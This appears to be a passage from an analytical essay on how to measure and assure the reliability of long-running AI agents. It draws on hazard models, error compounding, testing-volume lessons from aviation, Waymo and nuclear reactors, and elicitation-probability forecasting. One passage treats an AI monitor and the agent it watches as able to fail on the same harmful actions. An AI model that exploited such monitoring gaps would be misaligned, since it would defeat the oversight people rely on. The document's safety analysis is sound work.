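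| Success rate on a 120-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k means a higher chance of success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and a lower chance on shorter ones. The horizon for high reliability is also very sensitive to k. At 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for leading models, the 99% horizon would be 6.5 minutes rather than 37 seconds. The half-second figure for people in the last column is hard to take literally, which suggests that the formula is unreliable so far from the middle of the data.

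Hamilton found no link between k and model size. Newer models did better because their hazard was lower throughout, while the shape of the curve stayed much the same. When k is 0.6, lowering the hazard by about a third throughout doubles every horizon. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. Its estimated k was similar to that of other AI models. This puzzled him, and he suspected that the data for any one model were too noisy.

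### Why the data do not settle the curve

METR uses neither of these formulas. It fits a log-logistic curve,

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β),

where β controls how steeply success falls with length. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and the log-logistic for seven others. The two are nearly identical between 20% and 80% success and then separate. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism, but he calls horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain".

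METR later tested Hamilton's curve and about ten other alternatives by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic curve predicted about equally well. Hamilton estimates that telling the two apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, many times METR's 230.

Estimates for long tasks can also depend heavily on failures on very easy ones. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell despite the better results because the fitted curve became steeper. One of METR's alternatives to this curve therefore caps the success rate at 99.5% for tasks of any length, prompted by research in which people fail trivial tasks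 once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If an agent fails more than 1% of even the shortest tasks, it has no 99% horizon.

It is also unclear whether the hazard falls during a task. Ord had suggested in a 2025 footnote that a mix of easy and hard tasks could explain the apparent fall. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The average hazard starts at 0.55 per hour. After five hours, 99% of the surviving attempts are on easy tasks, so the average has dropped to 0.11, even though the hazard has not changed on any task.

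METR's data cannot rule this out, because nobody followed an agent from its first hour to its tenth. The data show only that success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than they would under a constant hazard. Hamilton adds that length and difficulty are so closely linked in these tasks that the curves reflect both. A company that gives its hardest jobs to its longest-running agents should not count on the risk falling after the first hour.

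### From one-hour tests to a 100-hour episode

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent one-hour episodes, using a grader that would detect any failure, and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a one-hour episode fails is 0.03%, so the cumulative hazard H(1) is at most 0.0003. The developer now wants to let the agent work for 100 hours.

If the cumulative hazard grows as t^k, the limit for 100 hours is

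H(100) = 0.0003 × 100^k,

and the failure rate is at most 1 − e^(−H(100)). Time here means the agent's running time. The table gives illustrative calculations, all from the same clean test.

| How the cumulative hazard grows | Increase from 1 hour to 100 hours | Upper bound for a 100-hour episode |
|---|---|---|
| As t^0.6 (hazard falls) | 16 times | 0.5% |
| As t (hazard is constant) | 100 times | 3% |
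| As t² (hazard rises) | 10,000 times | 95% |
| Not at all until hour 50 | no fixed ratio | none |

In 1,000 such episodes, the developer would have to allow for 5 failures under the first assumption, 30 under the second and 950 under the third. The test cannot show which assumption is right, because it had no failures whose timing would show whether the hazard was rising or falling.

Growth as t² means the hazard rises steadily, so the hundredth hour is about 200 times as dangerous as the first. That may be too pessimistic for most failures, but it would be hard to rule out from the first hour alone. The last row covers any failure that needs a condition the test never reached, such as a memory too full to hold the original instructions.

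Running 100,000 one-hour episodes instead of 10,000 would lower the first three bounds to about 0.05%, 0.3% and 26%, but would leave the last row unchanged. The developer also can't simply use the 0.6 from Hamilton's analysis, because that analysis measured human working time and compared tasks of different difficulty. Choosing among the rows requires evidence about what changes inside an episode as it gets longer.

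### Why the error rate per step can rise

Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that required no outside knowledge or planning, so only its length could make it hard. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

Most of the models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But for Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The researchers also measured accuracy on each turn separately, counting an addition as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the conversation went on, so the hazard was rising.

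Accuracy might have declined because the conversation was longer or because it contained the models' own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, chose how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone had an effect. The models also did worse when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

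Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length, but not the effect of earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to it. The accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

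Most leading models now reason before they answer, so this form of self-conditioning may matter less. Removing old turns from the conversation also helped in the experiment, but only because the task never requires anything older than the latest total. *LUMINA* (2026) found that deleting history helped smaller models and could hurt larger ones.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up on the same Qwen3 models, shows that the rise depends on what a step requires. When the models kept a written counter and only had to add 1 to it at each turn, the counter stayed accurate, unlike the running total in the earlier study. But when they had to recognise codes they had seen before, they reported new codes as old ones more often late in the run. An agent's hazard can therefore stay flat for one kind of error and rise for another, and a short test might find both equally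 rare.

The error rate in these experiments can rise while Hamilton's hazard falls because the tasks differ in difficulty and in what counts as a failure. In the running-total task, every step is equally difficult, and any wrong total counts as a failure. METR's tasks vary in difficulty, and an agent passes if its final result is right, even if it made and corrected mistakes on the way.

Newer models also do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which a chain of events plays out correctly. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage chains was about a fifth of its score on short chains. The score fell much less when the same model ran inside OpenAI's programming agent, Codex CLI. A constant loss of roughly 13% per stage would produce a similar fall to the one without Codex CLI, so these results don't show that the risk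 per stage was rising.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) provides better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. It follows models through long data analyses and sorts their incorrect turns by cause. Problems specific to long work accounted for 52% (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of the errors. In the largest group, the model made no new mistake but used a wrong result from an earlier turn. Reasoning afresh at each turn would not prevent this, because the agent needs its earlier results to continue.

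### Recoverable and unrecoverable errors

The claim that errors must compound depends on the assumption that nobody corrects them. Wang and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how much correction matters. At each step, an agent is either clean, working from a mistake, or irreversibly failed. A clean agent makes a mistake with probability q. An agent working from a mistake recovers with probability r or fails irreversibly with probability b.

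Wang and colleagues set q at 3% and b at 5% for illustration. Without recovery, the agent has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without irreversible failure. If it has a 25% chance per step of recovering from a mistake, that rises to about 60%.

Changing b shows when errors compound. If b is zero, so that every mistake can be repaired, the chance that the agent is working from a mistake at any given moment settles at

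q/(q + r),

which is about 11% here, whether the episode has 100 steps or a million. If b stays at 5%, recovery only slows the decline. Even with the 25% recovery rate, just 1% of agents would get through 1,000 steps.

In the same model, a short test can mislead. Without recovery, only 1.4% of agents fail irreversibly within five steps, because an agent first has to make a mistake and then suffer its consequences. A tester who assumed a constant hazard would predict from this that 24% fail within 100 steps, but 89% do in the model.

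Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original error came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

These figures probably understate how well agents recover, because the sample excluded runs in which an agent repaired its mistake and succeeded. Another limitation is that an AI model (Claude) did the annotation. Still, the failures were often ones that a check could have caught. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which agents make small local repairs without going back to check their original assumptions.

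Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. Software could have restored the agent's memory to an earlier point, but the account would have kept its new name. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs.

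Asking a model to check its own work is not a reliable solution. Sinha and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this, partly because the models made new arithmetic errors while checking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction is particularly unlikely to fix. If that is right, better models will need outside checks as much as current ones do.

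#### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that catches errors before they take effect. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A single agent that got one move in a thousand wrong would have practically no chance of completing it without a mistake.

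The system makes a separate call to the model for each move. The input to each call contains only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so it never includes a long history of the model's own errors. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collects answers until one has three more votes than any other. It discards any answer that is too long or badly formatted, because the researchers had found that such answers were more often wrong.

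If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), an answer that needs a lead of k votes is right with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then about 0.1%, compared with about 65% for a lead of two votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

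Using the small model gpt-4.1-mini, the system completed the puzzle without an error. This disproves the general claim that a model that sometimes makes mistakes on individual steps must fail on long tasks of any realistic length. But this was one run on a puzzle with favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step was of nearly the same kind, and a short description of the position contained everything the next step needed. They acknowledge that some important tasks may not divide into steps like these.

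Voting also depends on errors being scattered. In two trials on 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a step 60% of the time, voting with a lead of three would choose that answer 77% of the time. Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting in their task, probably in part because their voters shared the same long history and so tended to make the same mistakes.

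### Harmful actions

All of these data concern failing at a task. No one has measured whether harmful actions, such as leaking a password or deleting someone's files, follow the same curve. One reason to expect a difference is that an agent that gets stuck in the first hour may do no further damage, while one that works successfully for 100 hours has far more opportunities to do harm. A lower hazard for task failure could therefore come with more harmful actions per episode. The agent may also gain access to important systems only late in its work, which would spread those opportunities unevenly.

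Many harmful actions also cannot be undone. An agent cannot take back a password it has sent to a stranger, though it can correct a wrong total ten steps later. For actions that cannot be undone, the chance of at least one failure can only grow with the length of the episode, and a check helps only if it comes before the action. Meyerson's system checks before the action, but voting would not stop an action that appears in most of the model's answers.

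Researchers could measure the hazard of a particular action directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 20 steps and recorded when each one first took a "claim" action, which ended its episode. The analysis used the formula

ln(h/(1 − h)) = α_t + Xβ,

where h is the chance of a claim at step t if the agent has not yet made one, α_t is a separate baseline for each step, and Xβ covers the experimental conditions. The separate baselines let the hazard rise or fall without assuming a Weibull or any other curve. Agents that never made a claim count as having lasted 20 steps, with no assumption about step 21.

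The same method would work for leaked passwords or deleted files if the episodes were long enough and these failures common enough to give a usable number of failure times. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 hours, a study would need about 100,000 hours of operation to record ten cases, which would show only roughly whether the hazard was rising or falling.

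## How many long episodes assurance would take

A tester who doesn't know how the hazard changes during an episode can run test episodes as long as the real ones. The rule of three then applies to whole episodes, whatever happens inside them. The difficulty is the amount of testing required, which engineers calculated for aircraft and cars well before the question arose for AI agents.

### Flight software

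In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would have to run such software, flight control for example, to measure its reliability. In their main example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. If its failure rate is constant, it will run for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers can shorten the wait by running several copies at once.

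| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion hours (1,141,550 years) |
| 10 | 1 billion hours (114,155 years) |
| 100 | 100 million hours (11,415 years) |
| 10,000 | 1 million hours (114 years) |

A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, so an adequate test would take even longer. By the rule of three, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 342 years without a failure to show the one-in-a-billion rate with 95% confidence. Flight computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

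Software usually improves during testing, because engineers fix the faults they find. A reliability growth model extrapolates that improvement to predict the failure rate after the latest fix, without retesting. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to earlier experimental data on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion requirement allows a failure chance of only about 3 in 10^15 per input. The fitted trend reached that level after 23 fixes.

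But each remaining fault appears less often than the one before. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The developer would also have to trust that the trend continues for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

Systems that receive inputs infrequently but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testing it takes a tenth of a second, the same requirement takes only 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli did not think this helped with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. They added that checking whether an answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

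### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock asked the same question about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND Corporation study that produced the figure of 275 million miles without a death. They also calculated how far the cars would have to drive if some failures occurred, and how long the driving would take a fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
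|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a test without failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, and at the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The test in the last row must also have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, that test would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

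#### The record in 2026

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven nearly as many miles as the smallest of the fatality figures. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Customers paid for much of this driving, so most of the evidence came after release. Waymo says it judges each software release by other methods beforehand and uses the mileage as a later check.

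Waymo still does not report a separate result for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for that result to be statistically significant. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal collisions involving its cars by late August and notes that nobody considered the Waymo at fault in any of them. One of the three happened in Dallas in August, after the mileage count ends. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), another car first struck the man who died.

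That leaves two deaths in 271.3 million miles. The multiplier for two failures is 6.30, so the 95% upper bound is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate of 1.09. Cars as dangerous as the average American driver would have had about a 43% chance of two deaths or fewer over that distance. The comparison is rough because Waymo drives mainly on city streets, while the national rate includes motorways and country roads.

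Counting only deaths that the car caused would favor the cars, because the human rate includes deaths in which the driver was blameless. The count would be zero, and the bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost equal to the human rate. Similarly, an AI tester has to decide before seeing the results whether to count harm that an agent does after a user's bad instruction or another program's error.

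The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure implies about 3 such crashes where 58 would be expected. Waymo produced these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the government, and outside researchers can check them.

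*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the general result for crashes. It compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had to judge each incident separately. They considered only 22% of 736 crashes across several companies serious enough for a police report.

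IIHS could not calculate a rate for the other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage. Crash counts alone can be misleading. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, as the company put more cars on the road. Counts of AI incidents can mislead in the same way when nobody publishes the number of episodes.

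Waymo drove about 221 million miles in the 18 months after the period covered by the IIHS data. At that pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take about 60 years. A growing fleet would need less time, but by then it would have exposed far more people to whatever risk remained.

Waymo cites a later RAND study as a reason not to wait for perfect cars. The study found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is good if the cars are known to be at least slightly safer, but the miles driven so far have not yet shown this for deaths.

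### Three test episodes for every real one

For an AI model that will run for N episodes in deployment, the rule of three requires 3N failure-free test episodes to limit the expected number of failures in deployment to one. If each test episode uses as much computing as a real one, testing would take three quarters of the total. A developer who can accept F expected failures needs only 3N/F test episodes, so a deployment of a billion episodes with up to 1,000 acceptable failures needs 3 million failure-free test episodes. The developer cannot choose a large F when even one failure is too many.

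A limit of one expected failure is a weak standard, because a model exactly at that limit has a 63% chance of failing at least once during the deployment. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an upper bound on Np of about 0.051 and a test 58 times as large as the deployment. If we instead average over a uniform prior, as in the earlier forecasting calculation, the test has to be 19 times as large.

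A model that only just meets the requirement will also probably fail the test. If its failure rate is exactly 1/N, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3N episodes without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the required 1/N.

### How long the tests would take

If A agents work in parallel and each episode lasts a time L, a clean test that limits the failure rate to p takes about

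3L/(pA)

of calendar time. The table gives illustrative calculations. They assume independent episodes, perfect grading and no pauses between episodes.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean episodes | Length of an episode | Agents in parallel | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 hour | 1,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 24 hours | 1,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days | 1,000 | 900 days |
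| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 hour | 10,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 24 hours | 10,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 days | 10,000 | 24.6 years |

A large developer could probably establish a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate of day-long episodes. That guarantee is modest, because a product with a million such episodes a day could still have 100 failures a day. Establishing a bound of 1 in a million would take 10,000 agents most of a year. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform would still need 100 days, even if they did nothing else.

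Those 3 million day-long episodes amount to 72 million agent-hours. At a hypothetical price of $5 an hour, they would cost $360 million. The test would cover only one version of one model on one mix of tasks. Some methods could estimate small failure probabilities from fewer episodes, but they need more information about how failures arise.

### What differs from aircraft

AI developers have a large advantage over aircraft builders because they can easily copy the system they are testing. A developer with enough computing power can start 10,000 agents in an afternoon. Showing that the agents meet the aviation requirement of one failure in a billion 10-hour episodes would take 342 years of testing without a failure on 10,000 agents, or 3.4 years on a million.

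However, running more copies does not shorten an episode. A developer with 30,000 agents could run 30,000 month-long episodes at once, but would still wait a month for the results. Agents that run side by side may also fail together.

#### Shortening an episode

Some long episodes contain a lot of waiting. An agent that sends an email and gets a reply six hours later does very little in between, and a simulated environment could deliver the reply at once. Butler and Finelli found this kind of slow system feasible to test. Simulating the replies helps less with an agent that spends 24 hours writing and running code, because the model has to do all that work during the test as well.

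A tester might also start partway through an episode. Butler and Finelli noted that if the failure rate changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, by putting the system into a random state typical of that point and feeding it random inputs. For an AI agent, a tester could save the conversation and files at hour 20 and restart from there many times.

But the tester can only get typical states for hour 20 by running agents for 20 hours. A thousand restarts from one saved state also provide much less evidence than a thousand separate episodes, because the restarts are closely related. Restarting from saved states would be most useful for testing a known danger late in the episode, such as when an agent gains access to a company's payment system.

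#### Finding enough long tasks

Realistic long tasks are scarce. METR's suite of 228 tasks had only five that would take a person 16 hours or more. Building such a task means creating an environment that stays believable for days, with files, accounts and perhaps other people to deal with.

Suppose a tester ran 30,000 episodes on five tasks, 6,000 on each, with a within-task correlation of 0.5. By the design-effect formula, the episodes would count as about ten independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 26%. The beta-binomial model gives a bound of about 6%. Even the lower bound is about 600 times the 0.01% that 30,000 independent episodes would support. For long episodes, a shortage of tasks may therefore limit assurance more than computing power does.

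Self-driving cars do not have this problem, because they meet new traffic every day. AI developers can get similar variety from real work, as Anthropic presumably does with its internal agents. But failures in real work have real consequences, so it is better for testing for failures that a company can tolerate than for those it is trying to rule out.

#### Grading the records

Someone or something also has to examine each episode. If a person needed one hour to review the record of a 24-hour episode, 30,000 episodes would take 15 working years and 3 million would take 1,500. Developers would have to use AI graders for most of this review, and the bound would then depend on the graders' detection rate. Long records probably make grading harder, since a harmful action may be one line among thousands and may look reasonable unless the grader considers an instruction from 15 hours earlier.

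### After a failure and a fix

The calculations so far assume that the test finds no failures. A large test may well find one, and the developer will then fix it and want to know how much more testing is enough. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) studies this question for a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency.

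The reactor's owner had offered to show that the system would fail on at most one in 1,000 demands, which are situations that require a shutdown. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. If the system failed during the test, engineers would have to remove the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the same test. This seemed cautious because it did not count the successes before the failure.

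Littlewood and Wright showed that repeating the original test is too lenient after an early failure, because it ignores that failure. If the system's only failure is on its 1,000th demand, it then needs 5,635 further clean demands for the same confidence, about 1,000 more than in the original test. The number rises to 6,634 if the failure is on the first demand and falls to 2,033 if it is on the last demand of the test.

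A test that a model passes only by having no failures is too lenient when a developer can repeat it without limit. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 episodes has only a 5% chance of passing a test of 30,000 episodes. But if the developer runs the test 20 times, with an ineffective fix after each failure, the model has a 64% chance of passing at least once. A reader who sees only the passing test would not know about the failed ones.

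Littlewood and Wright preferred a stricter rule, based on a forecast instead of a bound on the failure rate. In one version, testing continues until there is a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will produce no failures. They chose 46 so that a test without failures would again need 4,602 demands. The two requirements differ once failures occur.

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for a 99% chance that the next 46 are clean |
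|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the forecast rule, each failure adds slightly more than the length of the original test. Even a system that fails on the 4,602nd demand needs 4,627 more. Littlewood and Wright argued that users want to know how the system will behave, which a bound on the failure rate does not show. Someone who is 99% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 could put the remaining 1% on a far higher rate.

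They also gave a version for systems that run continuously, which would suit agents that never switch off. After j failures in a total of t hours, the chance that the next t₀ hours are clean is

[t/(t + t₀)]^(j+1),

if failures occur at a constant rate and every rate seemed equally plausible before the test. To reach a 95% chance of 1,000 clean hours, an agent needs 19,000 hours of testing with no failures, about 38,500 with one and about 58,000 with two.

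Both rules use only the totals, so they also work when episodes run in parallel or in batches. In the test of 30,000 day-long episodes on 1,000 agents, a single failure at the end would add about 17 days if the developer wants to keep the same bound on the failure rate. A forecast rule set to the same initial length would add about 31 days. Two or three failures could therefore extend a one-month test to several months.

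Littlewood and Wright assumed that a fix leaves the failure rate unchanged. Nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the rate, though assuming no improvement may seem harsh. They admitted that the assumption can also be too generous, because a fix may introduce a worse fault, and they did not try to model this. The problem is probably greater for AI models, because retraining a model to remove one behavior may alter others, whereas an engineer can limit a change in ordinary code to a few lines.

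### When a new model arrives

A 300-day test is not much use if the developer replaces the model every few months. The obvious solution is to combine results from successive versions, as Waymo does with most of its mileage. Waymo points out that safety researchers routinely group different versions of a technology, such as emergency braking from several manufacturers, and that splitting the data would make the results less precise.

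Combined results describe an average, however. Suppose three successive models each complete a million episodes without a failure. Together, these results show with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is at most 1 in a million. If the other two models never fail, the newest could still have a rate of 3 in a million. If it had also contributed only 10,000 of the 3 million episodes, its rate could be as high as 1 in 3,300 at the same confidence level.

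Zhao and colleagues suggest one reason why a self-driving car's old results might still count after its software changes. If a simple safety subsystem prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate may stay about the same as the learned part of the car changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a changed driving system will get into different dangerous situations, which the safety subsystem may handle less well.

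The same caution applies to an agent with a fixed set of permissions. A filter that blocks all commands to delete a database will still block them after a new model replaces the old one. But a more capable model may destroy the data in a way the old model never tried, and the filter's clean record is no evidence about whether it will.

More modestly, growth models could help companies plan their tests. Zhao and colleagues concluded this after applying several of them to 51 months of Waymo's data on disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over from the car. They checked the models' forecasts against what happened next and corrected them for past errors. They did not treat the fall in disengagements as proof of safety. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more and fail to take over when necessary, and people who supervise AI agents may well do the same.

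### Dividing the requirement between two systems

The reactor test was feasible because the requirement was no stricter than 1 failure in 1,000 demands. According to Littlewood and Wright, the owner could accept this because the plant had other defenses, including a simple backup system without software. The owner also had a simulator that could produce realistic demands in the right proportions, and everyone agreed that testers could tell whether the system had responded correctly. Few developers of long-running agents could claim to have such a simulator or an agreed way to tell whether an agent has acted correctly.

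Testers could still try to divide the requirement between the agent and a separate monitor. Suppose the agent attempts a harmful action in at most 1 in 1,000 episodes, and the monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 of those attempts. Harm would then occur in at most 1 in a million episodes. Testing the agent would take about 3,000 episodes with no harmful attempts, and testing the monitor would take about 3,000 planted attempts, all caught. With 95% confidence in each bound, the combined confidence would be at least 90%. These tests would be far smaller than a direct test, which requires 3 million episodes.

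The calculation holds only if the monitor catches real attempts as reliably as planted ones. Aviation engineers made a similar assumption when they hoped to reach very low failure rates by running several separately written programs and letting them vote, which relies on the programs failing independently. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the required level, and that the other arguments for it were too weak. If the monitor is an AI model with similar training to the agent, both may misjudge the same action. Checking directly that this happens in fewer than 1 in a million episodes would again take 3 million episodes.

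## Forecasting deployment failures from the worst test results

The tests described so far record each episode as a pass or a failure, so a clean result provides little evidence about rare failures unless the test is very large. A language model's answers are partly random, so a tester can learn more by measuring how likely each request is to cause a failure. For example, a model might refuse two harmful requests when a tester tries each of them once, but comply with one of them once in a hundred tries and with the other once in a billion.

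Jones and colleagues turned this idea into a forecasting method. They measured the probabilities for a few hundred queries, estimated how quickly the highest ones rise as the number of queries grows, and extended that trend to deployments up to about a thousand times larger.

### Elicitation probability

A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a randomly sampled answer from the model to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. Averaging it over all queries gives the failure rate for single answers.

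A tester can measure the probability of a bad answer directly by asking the same query many times and counting the bad answers. Estimating a probability near one in a million this way takes millions of answers. A faster method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token. The tester writes out one particular bad answer, runs the model over it once, and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. The result is exact even if it is 10^−20, but it covers only that wording. The model might be far more likely to give the same information in other words.

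Jones and colleagues used the fast method for most of their experiments. In some, they measured only the probability of one revealing keyword, given the words before it in the sentence. That probability is higher, but it applies to a real attack only if the attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

### Three measures of risk

The method forecasts three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

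- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. It measures how well the most effective attack works.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once.

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.01% and no query comes near the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is above 99.99%.

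Usually, though, a few queries with high elicitation probabilities account for most of the risk. A tester therefore needs to know the elicitation probability that only one query in 10,000, or one in a million, exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries will rarely include a query above that level, so the tester has to extrapolate.

### The straight-line forecast

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

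ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37, and a probability of 99% has a score of 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so a line drawn through the scores can continue indefinitely without predicting a probability above 1.

The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Its central theorem concerns the highest value in a large random sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that highest value approaches one of three standard forms, whatever the original distribution looked like. Jones and colleagues assumed that the scores lead to the Gumbel form, and that the share of queries scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), therefore follows a straight line on a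 logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b.

Since log(1/n) is −log n, solving for Q gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print this last formula with a minus sign before b, which appears to be a mistake. The plus sign follows from their previous line, and *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, ICML 2026), a paper on the same method, also uses it. Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, e^(−e^(−Q)).

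To find a and b, the tester fits a line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score is the estimate of the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth-highest is the estimate for one in 100. The other 990 queries affect the forecast only by showing how rare the top ten are.

#### An example

Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 query has 10^−4. The size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. A straight line on this scale means that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the next values are 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19.

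The last column of the table gives the aggregate risk, on the assumption that the same line describes every query.

| Number of queries | Forecast worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
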